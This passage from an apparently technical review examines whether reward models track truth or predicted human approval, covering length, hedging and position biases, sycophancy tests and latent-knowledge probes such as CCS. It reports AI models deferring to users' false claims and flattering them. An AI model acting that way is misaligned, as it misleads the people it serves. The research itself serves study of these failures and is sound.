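In 2023, Clymer and colleagues tested reward models on three sets of such questions. The one trained on abstract puzzles scored 13.2% on the first set, compared with 36.8% zero-shot and a target-tuned capability of 100%. The puzzle labels gave the correct solutions, so the reward model wasn't trained on rater mistakes. If it was predicting human judgement, it must have relied on what the network had learned about people in pretraining. It also didn't favour human failings on every test, since it scored 94.4% on one of the study's sycophancy tests.

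The target-tuned figure may overstate what the network could do before tuning. In every variation on the bat and ball, the right answer is half the tempting one, so a model tuned on a few hundred of them could learn to pick the smaller number. Clymer and colleagues suspect that tuning taught their models new skills on other simple tasks, such as ordering materials by density, where LLaMA-7B reached 99% after tuning.

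It is also unclear how many raters would make the mistake. Raters who see both answers can check them by adding up the prices, so fewer would probably choose "10 cents" in a comparison than would give it as their own answer. If 30% of raters chose it, a reward model that predicted the majority's choice on every pair would score 100%, not 13.2%.

### Testing one cue at a time

With an added cue, researchers can compare a reward model's choices before and after a single change:

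1. Collect pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and record which answer in each pair the reward model scores higher.
2. Add the cue to the wrong answer, leave everything else alone, and score the pair again. If the cue is one that might lower a score, such as an expression of doubt, add it to the correct answer instead.
3. Repeat the second step with a control cue that should not matter, such as a neutral sentence of the same length.
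4. Show the original and altered pairs to human raters, with no rater seeing both versions of a pair.

The accuracy drop is the accuracy on the original pairs minus the accuracy on the altered ones. The flip rate counts only the correct choices that the cue overturned:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after}}{\text{pairs judged correctly before}}$$

Suppose a reward model judges 160 of 200 pairs correctly. Adding an invented citation to the wrong answers changes 40 of its choices from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. Adding a neutral sentence instead changes 12 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right.

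| Added to the wrong answer | Accuracy | Accuracy drop | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | | |
| Invented citation | 62% | 18 points | 25% |
| Neutral sentence | 79% | 1 point | 7.5% |

Without the control, a developer might attribute the whole 25% to the citation, although almost any added sentence would have flipped some comparisons where the scores were close. Chance flips affect the accuracy drop less, because the flips that correct errors partly offset the ones that introduce them.

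A good control cue changes a response without changing its content. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) altered only spelling and punctuation to test how fragile measurements of bias are. However, its judges had to identify which option a response supported rather than which response was better. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) shifted a judge's internal representation in the direction associated with a particular cue, which changed its scores as the cue itself would. As a control, they made shifts of the same size in random directions, which had roughly a tenth of the effect.

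### When a bias counts as predicted approval

A reward model that predicts approval should respond to a cue as its human raters do. Only a bias that the raters share, in the same direction and to the same extent, is evidence that the model predicts approval. If a cue sways the model but not the raters, the model has learned something other than what they approve of. A cue that sways only the raters is also evidence against the model predicting approval.

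*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) argues that developers who want automated judges to agree with people should correct the judges' biases relative to human preferences, because correcting for a feature that people and models both value could widen the gap between them. Developers who want correct answers would still have to remove a bias that favours wrong ones, even if people share it.

Flip rates don't reliably show whether a bias is equally strong in people and reward models. Suppose a citation on the wrong answer lowers the share of raters who choose the correct one from 80% to 60%. A reward model that fits these raters perfectly would reduce its score gap from $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ to $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. It would still choose the correct answer every time, so its flip rate would be zero. If the citation instead lowered the share from 60% to 45%, a perfectly fitted model would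 flip on every such pair, although only 15% of raters had changed their choice. Researchers should compare the change in the model's score gap with the change in the raters' log-odds, or at least compare the model's choice with the majority's on each pair.

Comparing totals is not enough either, because a reward model and a majority of raters could each prefer the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs and still disagree on 80 of them.

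### Length

In the length test by Fein and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote a wrong solution to each school mathematics problem, a right one of similar length, and a padded version of the right one. A reward model that judged by correctness should choose the right solution over the wrong one equally often, whether or not the right one was padded.

| Reward model | Accuracy with a correct solution of about 170 words | Accuracy with one of about 480 words | Change in points |
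|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

All four newer models were less accurate when the right solution was long. This drop may be partly justified, because a small language model could introduce mistakes when it triples a solution's length. The newer models' scores rose with length across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, so they do not penalise length in general. Longer answers on that test may often be better, whereas the padding in the long solutions added nothing to the mathematics.

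### Hedging and the order of options

Fein and colleagues also tested expressions of doubt by starting an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for added uncertainty, they argue that a reward model able to answer the question should score

$$r(C) \geq r(C+U) \geq r(I+U) \geq r(I)$$

The models often broke this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points across four benchmarks. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard leaderboard, scored the hedged correct answer above a plainly stated wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged one higher in fewer than 1% of cases.

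The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer, though a penalty might be reasonable when it could. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the direct wording of the correct answer at least 99% of the time, whether or not they had picked out that answer from the unhedged options. One exception elsewhere was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 62.6% of the time on a set of questions with plausible wrong answers.

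Fein and colleagues also added a low, medium or high confidence label to the correct answer, then checked whether the models favoured higher confidence on the questions they had judged correctly. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for DeBERTa.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models used as judges penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. The results above would fit a model that predicts human approval if human raters penalised hedging just as heavily, so the earlier work is some evidence against that explanation. It is only indirect evidence about the 22.6-point drop, because it did not concern scalar reward models.

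A generative judge usually reads both answers together and may favour the first. A scalar reward model scores each answer separately, so Fein and colleagues tested for position bias by changing the order in which the prompt listed the possible answers. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the four newer models favoured the first over the last. Moving the correct option from one end of the list to the other changed DeBERTa's accuracy on mathematics by 37.2 points. The same move changed Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy by 24.3 points on mathematics and not at all on BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks. These differences are hard to explain by a simple habit among raters of favouring early options.

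### Twelve biases in one benchmark

Researchers have catalogued many other cues, mostly in generative judges. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists appeals to authority and majority opinion alongside length, position and several more. Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models and eleven generative judges for twelve such biases in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (2026). They started with 500 pairs of answers per bias from HelpSteer3-Preference. For style cues, a language model added the feature to the answer people had rejected and removed it from the one they had preferred. The table gives the lowest and highest flip rates for every bias except sycophancy.

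| Cue | Scalar reward models | Generative judges |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length in the worse answer | 12.5–38.2% | 11.2–73.8% |
| Citation or authority in the worse answer | 3.5–12.4% | 3.1–62.5% |
| Attractive formatting of the worse answer | 20.4–50.2% | 12.2–61.9% |
| Assertive wording of the worse answer | 6.3–28.1% | 5.9–68.4% |
| Emotional tone of the worse answer | 4.7–14.9% | 3.0–51.4% |
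| Specific-sounding detail in the worse answer | 7.8–38.2% | 1.4–75.1% |
| Statement of gender before the better answer | 15.2–35.2% | 8.9–27.8% |
| Statement of race before the better answer | 18.0–55.0% | 12.7–40.4% |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | Not tested | 8.8–43.6% |
| "Wait" and similar words before the worse answer | Not tested | 7.1–33.7% |
| Worse answer shown first | Not tested | 7.9–52.8% |

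Formatting had a large effect on scalar reward models, while citations had little. The two newest Skywork models tested had an overall flip rate of 11.4%, compared with 20.6–26.6% for the other five scalar models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rate to larger and better-filtered preference data. They also found that models that were accurate on the original pairs were not always robust.

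The flip rate does not subtract the effect of a control cue, which matters most for identity statements. In one example, Zhou and colleagues place "I am a woman" in front of an answer about decimals. They attribute the resulting flips to discriminatory associations, but part of the penalty may be for opening with something irrelevant. Testing a neutral opening such as "I am writing this on a Tuesday" would help separate the two effects.

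The benchmark also provides little evidence about predicted approval, because its labels record what people preferred before the change. If the cue would have swayed those people too, a reward model that correctly predicted their new choice would be marked as biased. Zhou and colleagues rechecked the rewritten pairs and those with statements of identity, but they used another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro. They kept only the pairs where its choice matched the original human label, which may have removed some of those where the cue was most persuasive.

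Using fresh human labels as the reference instead would create a different problem, because any test that does so will miss errors that people and the model share (*AltRA-Test*, 2026). In the paper's simulations, when only the human annotators were biased, a judge better than the annotators passed about 90% of the time instead of always. To tell whether a reward model tracks truth or approval, researchers need both checked answers and human ratings of the altered pairs.

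AllenAI-Llama-8B, one of three reward models in both studies, responded to length in opposite ways. In Fein and colleagues' test, it favoured correct mathematical solutions less when they were padded. In Zhou and colleagues' test, it switched to the worse answer in 38.2% of cases when that answer was lengthened and the better one shortened. The second test used mostly ordinary chatbot requests, for which raters may value thoroughness. Comparing reward models with people therefore requires the same kind of task as well as the same cue.

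### People and reward models on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* comes closest to the comparison that the rule requires. For each feature (length, list formatting, jargon or vagueness), a language model rewrote 100 answers to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it. Researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted.

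The four reward models, trained on an earlier Skywork dataset, disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the pairs for list formatting. The models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time, so people must have preferred it in most pairs too. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. They also disagreed substantially on length, even though they preferred the longer answer only 60.1% of the time. These are mostly pairs of acceptable answers that differ in style, so the study does not show how often a shared preference for lists would lead people and reward models to the same wrong answer.

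Xu and colleagues tested seven language models that scored single answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable cues, such as a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, generally affected scores more than favourable ones. They also collected some human ratings, in which people rated the quality of answers about the same after slight changes to length or emotional tone. When those changes moved a model's score, the shift therefore did not reflect human opinion. The human ratings did not cover citations, claims about reviewers or statements about the author.

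*Faithful or Fabricated?* also describes an earlier comparison of human and model judges, which found weaknesses involving authority cues and formatting. Such a weakness fits the idea that reward models predict human approval only if it is about equally strong in humans and models.

| Cue | Human response | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | Similar to that of reward models | Approval-predicting |
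| Jargon and vagueness | Often the opposite choice | Neither truth nor approval |
| Added length | Little effect in slight rewrites; frequent disagreement in longer ones | Mostly neither |
| Hedging | Reportedly no penalty | Probably neither |
| Emotional tone | Little effect in slight rewrites | Probably neither |
| Order of options in the prompt | No ratings of the same prompts | Probably neither, as the direction varies between models |
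| Citations, majority claims, assertive wording, specific detail, statements of identity, words suggesting second thoughts, order of the two answers | No ratings of the same pairs that show the size of the effect | Undecided |
| Cognitive Reflection Test questions | No ratings of the same pairs | Undecided |

Even the result for list formatting has another possible explanation, since lists may be common in the text that the underlying networks learned from. How to interpret the result for jargon depends on which raters should count. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time, while the people who judged the test pairs tended to prefer plainer wording. A reward model that learned the training raters' slight preference, and applied it wherever the answers were otherwise equal, would choose jargon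 almost every time. It would be predicting the approval of the raters it was trained on, and would appear to fail at predicting approval only because different people judged the test.

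## What reward models do with flattering answers

Prompts often reveal what the user believes or hopes to hear. A sycophantic answer can use this to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. Rewarding such answers seems the most natural mistake for a reward model that predicts approval, because people tend to like being agreed with.

### Agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) distinguishes two forms of sycophancy. In sycophantic agreement, a language model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked neutrally. For example, a model that would otherwise answer 6 agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery, such as "You are brilliant", and can accompany a right or a wrong answer. Both differ from genuine agreement, where the user's claim is true.

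To test whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise have a common source inside a network, researchers averaged its activations over answers with each behaviour and over answers without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that behaviour in the network's activation space. In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly the same in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise had a similarity below 0.2 with both of the others in every layer. Adding a behaviour's direction to the activations as the model answered had a strong effect on that behaviour and almost none on the other two. Two smaller models behaved in the same way.

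These networks write answers rather than score them, so a reward model might be organised differently. But the result is a reason to test agreement and compliments separately, since a reward model that gives low scores to agreement with false claims could still overrate compliments. Fein and colleagues, for instance, measured only agreement.

### How a flattery test works

To test for sycophancy, researchers keep the question and the correct answer fixed and vary only the view the user states. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), the first large study of sycophancy in deployed assistants, reports several such tests on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one, the user names a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In another, the user challenges a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?" In a third, the user asks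 for an analysis of a famous poem but names the wrong poet. A tentative wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, and one early assistant, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged.

To test a reward model this way, researchers use it to score the same two answers after each version of the prompt. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answers are "Canberra" and "Sydney".

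| What the user adds | Score of "Canberra" minus score of "Sydney" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.0 |
| "I think it's Canberra" | +1.8 |
| "I think it's Sydney" | −0.3 |

The user's view changes the gap by 2.1 points and reverses the choice in the last row, whereas a reward model that scored only correctness would show the same gap in every row. The middle row controls for the effect of adding any sentence.

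A model that predicts human approval would show this reversal only if raters also preferred "Sydney". The rater is often not the user, and a rater who knows the capital may well prefer the correction. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might still favour agreement because they find it kinder or share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions matter much, the bias should be strongest where the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

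### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues looked for a preference for answers that agree with the user in 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from these features alone. It predicted 71.3% of held-out comparisons correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (roughly 72%).

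Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer won, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A reward model that learned a preference of 56 to 44 for agreement would add $\ln(0.56/0.44)$, or 0.24 points, to an agreeing answer's score, which is enough to decide only close comparisons. But an average over many kinds of conversation could hide a much stronger preference for agreement in some of them.

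*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found similar variation in three preference datasets, including hh-rlhf. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The pressure toward agreement depended on whether the user's claim was valid, how open the user seemed to correction, the subject, and how the developers had collected the labels. A reward model that fitted these labels well would therefore not favour flattery uniformly.

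Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Optimising answers against it more strongly increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. They then added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model reads. Best-of-N sampling produced more truthful answers with this request than without it, so the reward model could evidently reward truthful answers more than it did by default.

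Finally, they compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistake with answers that corrected it. People and reward models both tended to prefer the correction, but chose the sycophantic answer in a non-negligible share of cases. Reward models therefore err in the same direction as human raters, as we would expect if they learn to predict approval, but both chose the correct answer more often than they would if they simply preferred flattery.

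### Five newer reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for flattery, the same five they had tested for length and hedging. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct option highest when the user expressed no view. They then added a suggestion from the user and recorded how often the model's top choice agreed with it.

| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong (ideally 0%) | Agrees when the user is right (ideally 100%) |
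|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

All five models gave up correct choices to agree with a mistaken user. The second column helps show how much of this is sycophancy. DeBERTa followed the user about equally often whether the suggestion was true or false, so its earlier correct choices had little influence once the user made a suggestion. Skywork-Llama-8B abandoned the right answer in 10.7% of cases even when the user had just endorsed it, so some of its 30.8% rate with a mistaken user may come simply from adding a sentence. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never abandoned an answer the user had endorsed, so its 58.3% rate with a mistaken user is the clearest sign of deference in the table.

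AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B both start from Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters, but the first deferred to mistaken users nearly twice as often. That gap more likely comes from their reward training than from their size or model family. Size seems to help within the Skywork series, where the larger Qwen model deferred about half as often as the smaller one. This agrees with the optimistic prediction that larger reward models copy fewer errors, but the comparison covers only two models.

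The rates are also high for a bias that averages only 0.24 points. Either these models learned a stronger preference for agreement than the raters in hh-rlhf showed, or the models' preference for the correct answer was often slight. Human choices on the same questions would help settle this, but the study did not collect them.

### How a rater's bias grows in training

Shapira and colleagues trace a path from biased labels to a sycophantic assistant. It starts with their condition on mixed pairs. With $a$ for an agreeing answer and $c$ for a correcting one, the raters' average log-odds are

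$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(a \succ c)}{1 - P(a \succ c)}\right]$$

The average runs over the answers that the language model gives before reinforcement learning. The reward favours agreement if $B$ is positive. Training with a KL penalty then changes the probability of each answer $y$ as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{k\, r(y)}$$

Here $k$ is the optimisation pressure, which rises as the developer weakens the penalty.

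Suppose a language model responds to a mistaken user by agreeing warmly 20% of the time, agreeing curtly 20% of the time and correcting the user 60% of the time. Suppose also that 70% of raters prefer warm agreement to the correction and 40% prefer curt agreement to it. If the correction scores 0, the log-odds of these preferences give warm agreement a score of 0.85 and curt agreement a score of −0.41. The average of the two is 0.22, so the reward favours agreement on average. At $k = 1$, training multiplies the probabilities of warm and curt agreement by 2.33 and 0.67, then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 100%. The total share of agreement rises from 40% to 50%.

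The second row of the table shows what happens if each kind of agreement is ten points less popular.

| Raters who prefer warm and curt agreement to the correction | $B$ | Agreement before training | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 40% | +0.22 | 40% | 50% | 66% | 91% |
| 60% and 30% | −0.22 | 40% | 39% | 45% | 63% |

In the second row, the reward favours correction on average, and gentle optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. But stronger optimisation makes agreement more common, because the language model shifts toward the one kind of agreement that raters like. A few highly rewarded agreeing answers can then outweigh many poorly rewarded ones, so the sign of $B$ predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak.

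The prediction is also less certain when the raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry form. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement still gets the higher average reward if $B$ exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's error on mixed pairs. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model is off by two percentage points on average, the margin is 0.22, slightly more than the value of $B$ in the first row of the table.

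Amplification also depends on how often the language model agrees to begin with. If it agreed with mistaken users 1% of the time, with half of those answers warm and half curt, the reward in the first row would raise this to only 1.5% at $k = 1$.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistaken view. They added such views to factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' tests, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt, and scored them with the models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling chose agreeing answers more often on these prompts and less often on the rest. The results support the amplification account, but the experiment did not measure rater bias, so it cannot show that raters caused the models to favour agreement.

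OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too flattering. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary of the company's account, post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals, which reflect people's immediate reactions to an answer.

Changing the weights on reward signals can change which answers are rewarded, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose one signal subtracts 0.5 points from answers that endorse a false belief, and a second, based on immediate reactions, adds 1 point. If the second signal has a quarter of the total weight, such an answer loses 0.125 points overall, but if it has half, the answer gains 0.25. OpenAI's explanation fits this pattern, but it describes a single product update. Shapira and colleagues regard most evidence of this kind as observational,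 because it does not separate the effects of the reward and the optimisation method.

### Sycophancy without flattered raters

Reward models can also favour agreement after training on labels that contain no preference for it. Sycophancy-mimicry, one of the target sets Clymer and colleagues used, appears to derive from the test with wrongly attributed poems. The untuned LLaMA-30B was right on 51.6% of its pairs, and tuning on similar data raised this to 96.8%. A reward model trained on abstract puzzles reached 94.4%. One trained on everyday instructions and exam questions scored about 42%, lower than the untuned model, according to the study's published figures.

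Raters' enjoyment of agreement can hardly explain the difference between the two reward models, because neither set of labels recorded what raters liked. A more plausible explanation is that a good answer to an everyday instruction usually accepts what the user says and does what the user asks. A network could learn from this to favour going along with the user, whereas abstract puzzles contain no user opinions to go along with.

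The puzzle-trained model's failure on the Cognitive Reflection Test showed that it had not learned to recognise correct answers in general. Its success on sycophancy may also be partly superficial. Clymer and colleagues note that the preferred answers in their sycophancy sets often contain the same words, which a reward model could favour for an unrelated reason. A few examples from the target set were enough to reverse the poor generalisation from instruction data.

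Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They measured sycophancy in three open models after each stage of training, using three benchmarks. By the end of instruction tuning, before any preference training, every model's sycophancy score was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

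On a benchmark of social sycophancy, such as validating the user or accepting a doubtful premise, scores rose from 41–53% after pretraining to about 75–84% after instruction tuning. But on another benchmark, the tendency to give up a right answer when challenged was highest before any fine-tuning. Instruction data is therefore a likely source of some kinds of sycophancy, and pretraining a likely source of others.

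Rater bias may still have contributed indirectly, because instruction data can include answers written by earlier assistants that had gone through preference training. The preference stage in this study also used DPO or a related method instead of a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues found that a language model became more sycophantic after training against a reward model. Their theory is consistent with both results. If the reward is higher for agreement on a third of prompts and for correction on the rest, training can increase sycophancy in the first group, reduce it in the second, and barely change the average.

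These findings make high scores for sycophantic answers weaker evidence that a reward model is predicting human approval. A network that already associates helpful answers with agreement can give agreement high scores regardless of what its raters liked. This is closer to the view that reward models learn neither truth nor approval.

### Agreement as a response to evidence

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, question whether approval-seeking is needed to explain why models accept false claims. A user who says that Australia's capital is Sydney is supplying information, and a sensible judge who was unsure would give it some weight. They argue that sycophancy on factual questions occurs when this generally useful process goes wrong and the model gives the user's word more weight than it deserves.

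Researchers tested four recent assistants, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on multiple-choice questions that each had answered correctly. The researchers then added a claim that a wrong option was right and varied who made it. The assistants adopted the wrong option far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. They also followed a source more often when its stated record of accuracy was better. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, assistants that changed their answer mostly chose the source's option.

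In another comparison, half the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the same suggestions came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Claude Opus 5 therefore looked less sycophantic, but it was also much less willing to accept good information.

An experiment on two smaller open models suggests that deferring to users and deferring to reliable sources depend partly on the same weights. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set 1,000 weights to zero, chosen using only examples of deference to users. The models then deferred less to users, but they also responded less to experts, reference works and tool results, even when these would have corrected a mistake. Their general abilities remained largely intact. When the researchers chose the weights using examples with reliable sources instead, about a third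 of the selection was the same. Selections based on different examples of user deference overlapped by 70–85%, so shared weights only partly explain the behaviours.

An unsupported claim swayed the assistants more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so they may have been responding partly to the user and not only to the claim. In another test, the assistants were told either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference, but in both versions they were also told that their score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user.

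All of these experiments concern models that write answers, but the objection applies to reward models too. Suppose a reward model in effect gives Canberra a 60% chance of being right and Sydney 40%, and users who offer an opinion on such questions are right 70% of the time. Once a user says Sydney, the odds on Canberra become

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} = 0.64$$

or a chance of 39%, and scoring Sydney higher would be reasonable. If the reward model had started at 95%, it would still be at 89% after the user's claim and should not change its choice. Fein and colleagues excluded questions that the reward models got wrong without a suggestion, but not those that they only narrowly got right. If the deference they measured is ordinary updating, most of it should occur where the original gap between the scores was small.

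Researchers could also attribute the same mistaken view to a colleague of the user with the same expertise. If a reward model treats the view as evidence, its scores should shift toward agreeing answers by about the same amount in both cases. A larger shift when the view is the user's own would suggest that the model favours answers because the user would like them.

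## Whether a reward model that scores a falsehood higher knows the truth

Suppose a reward model scores the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon above the correct answer. Its underlying network may not represent the fact that the wall is too narrow to see from there, in which case the model could still be tracking correctness as well as its network allows. Alternatively, the network may represent this fact without the score depending on it. Only the second case is evidence that the reward model predicts approval, and even then the score could depend on something else, such as how familiar the answer sounds.

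Researchers disagree about whether a neural network can "know" anything. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, set that dispute aside and look for whatever in a network's weights leads to consistently successful predictions. In this sense, a reward model knows the truth about the Great Wall if something in its network reliably separates true claims about the wall from false ones, regardless of how it scores them.

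### Comparing the score with what the network could do

Clymer and colleagues approach the question with three accuracies, all measured on the target data:

- $S$ is the accuracy of the reward model trained on the source data.
- $Z$ is the zero-shot accuracy of the untuned language model.
- $T$ is the target-tuned capability, the accuracy the same language model reaches after tuning on the target task itself.

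They combine these into two measures:

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad \text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

Elicitation is meant to be the share of pairs the reward model gets right, out of those the network can judge. Differential elicitation is how much of that share reward training added. To estimate $T$, the researchers tried seven methods on at most 650 examples from the target task and kept the best result. The best method for 81% of the target sets was LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

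The table applies both measures to four of their LLaMA-30B reward models.

| Trained on | Tested on | $S$ | $Z$ | $T$ | Elicitation | Differential elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Mathematics | Unwanted personality traits | 65.0% | 87.2% | 100% | 0.65 | −0.22 |
| Abstract puzzles | Cognitive Reflection Test | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.13 | −0.24 |
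| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The first two models have almost the same elicitation, but training on code improved the untuned model's choices, while training on mathematics made them worse. The last two fail on nearly nine pairs in ten. Training on history hardly changed the language model's existing preferences, unlike training on puzzles.

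The elicitation formula assumes that a network can judge every pair it gets right, though some of those may be lucky guesses. Under that assumption, an elicitation of 0.63 means that the reward model misjudged over a third of the TruthfulQA pairs that its network could judge. But a reward model that chose at random on TruthfulQA would have an elicitation of $0.5/0.939 = 0.53$, so most of the 0.63 could be luck. The 0.13 on the Cognitive Reflection Test is much easier to interpret, because guessing would have given 0.5.

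### When tuning overstates what the network knew

These conclusions assume that $T$ measures what the network could already judge before tuning. But tuning can also teach new skills, which inflates $T$ and makes a reward model that lacks knowledge look as if it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. Suppose LLaMA-30B could recognise the true answer in only 60% of TruthfulQA pairs before tuning, and learned the rest from the 650 examples. The reward model's 58.8% would then be an elicitation of 0.98, and nearly all its errors would come from a lack of knowledge.

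Cues in the target data can also inflate $T$. In the study's sycophancy sets, particular prompts perfectly predicted the correct answers, so a tuned model could reach high accuracy without judging the answers. The researchers therefore measured $T$ on a reference version without those prompts. For most other target sets, the reference version was the target set itself. The negations in TruthfulQA's true answers are another cue that can inflate $T$.

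Even an accurate $T$ measures capability on only one narrow task. A network that learns to choose the right answer to bat-and-ball puzzles may have no general representation of correctness for a reward model to use. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring capability by tuning on a fixed, diverse set of instructions instead.

Farquhar and colleagues raise the more basic problem that labels record what people believe is true, while researchers want to measure what the network represents as true. There is no well-defined procedure for labelling what a network represents. If it represents a false claim as true, tuning it on correct labels may overwrite the error before anyone measures it.

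### Reading truth from activations

Researchers can avoid retraining the network by looking for truth in its internal activations. The simplest method takes the difference between two averages. If $h$ stands for the activations when the network reads a prompt and answer, the difference gives a direction in activation space:

$$d = \text{mean}(h_{\text{preferred}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{rejected}})$$

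To compare two new answers, researchers subtract the second answer's activations from the first's and choose the first answer if the result points the same way as $d$. Clymer and colleagues used the 48 attention heads (the parts of a network that combine information from different words) that best predicted the source labels. The method's weakness is that $d$ contains every average difference between good and bad answers, including differences in length and politeness.

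A contrast pair removes some of these features. Researchers show the network the same prompt and answer twice, and ask whether the answer follows the instruction, with "Yes" at the end of one copy and "No" at the end of the other. The length and tone of the answer are identical in both copies, so they should largely cancel when one set of activations is subtracted from the other. What remains should be the difference between a true verdict and a false one, plus the difference between the words "Yes" and "No":

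$$\text{good answer: } (\text{true} - \text{false}) + (\text{yes} - \text{no})$$
$$\text{bad answer: } (\text{false} - \text{true}) + (\text{yes} - \text{no})$$

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the words and leaves twice the difference between true and false. Clymer and colleagues call this contrastive representation arithmetic.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the method that *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* introduced, uses contrast pairs but no labels. It trains a probe to give each copy a probability $p$ of being true, and relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. After a step that removes the average difference between "Yes" and "No", training minimises

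$$\big[p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\big]^2 + \min\{p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}}\}^2$$

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the second penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. Swapping the two probabilities in each pair leaves the loss unchanged, so researchers still need some labels to find out which end of the direction means "true".

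### What these methods added on 15 hard shifts

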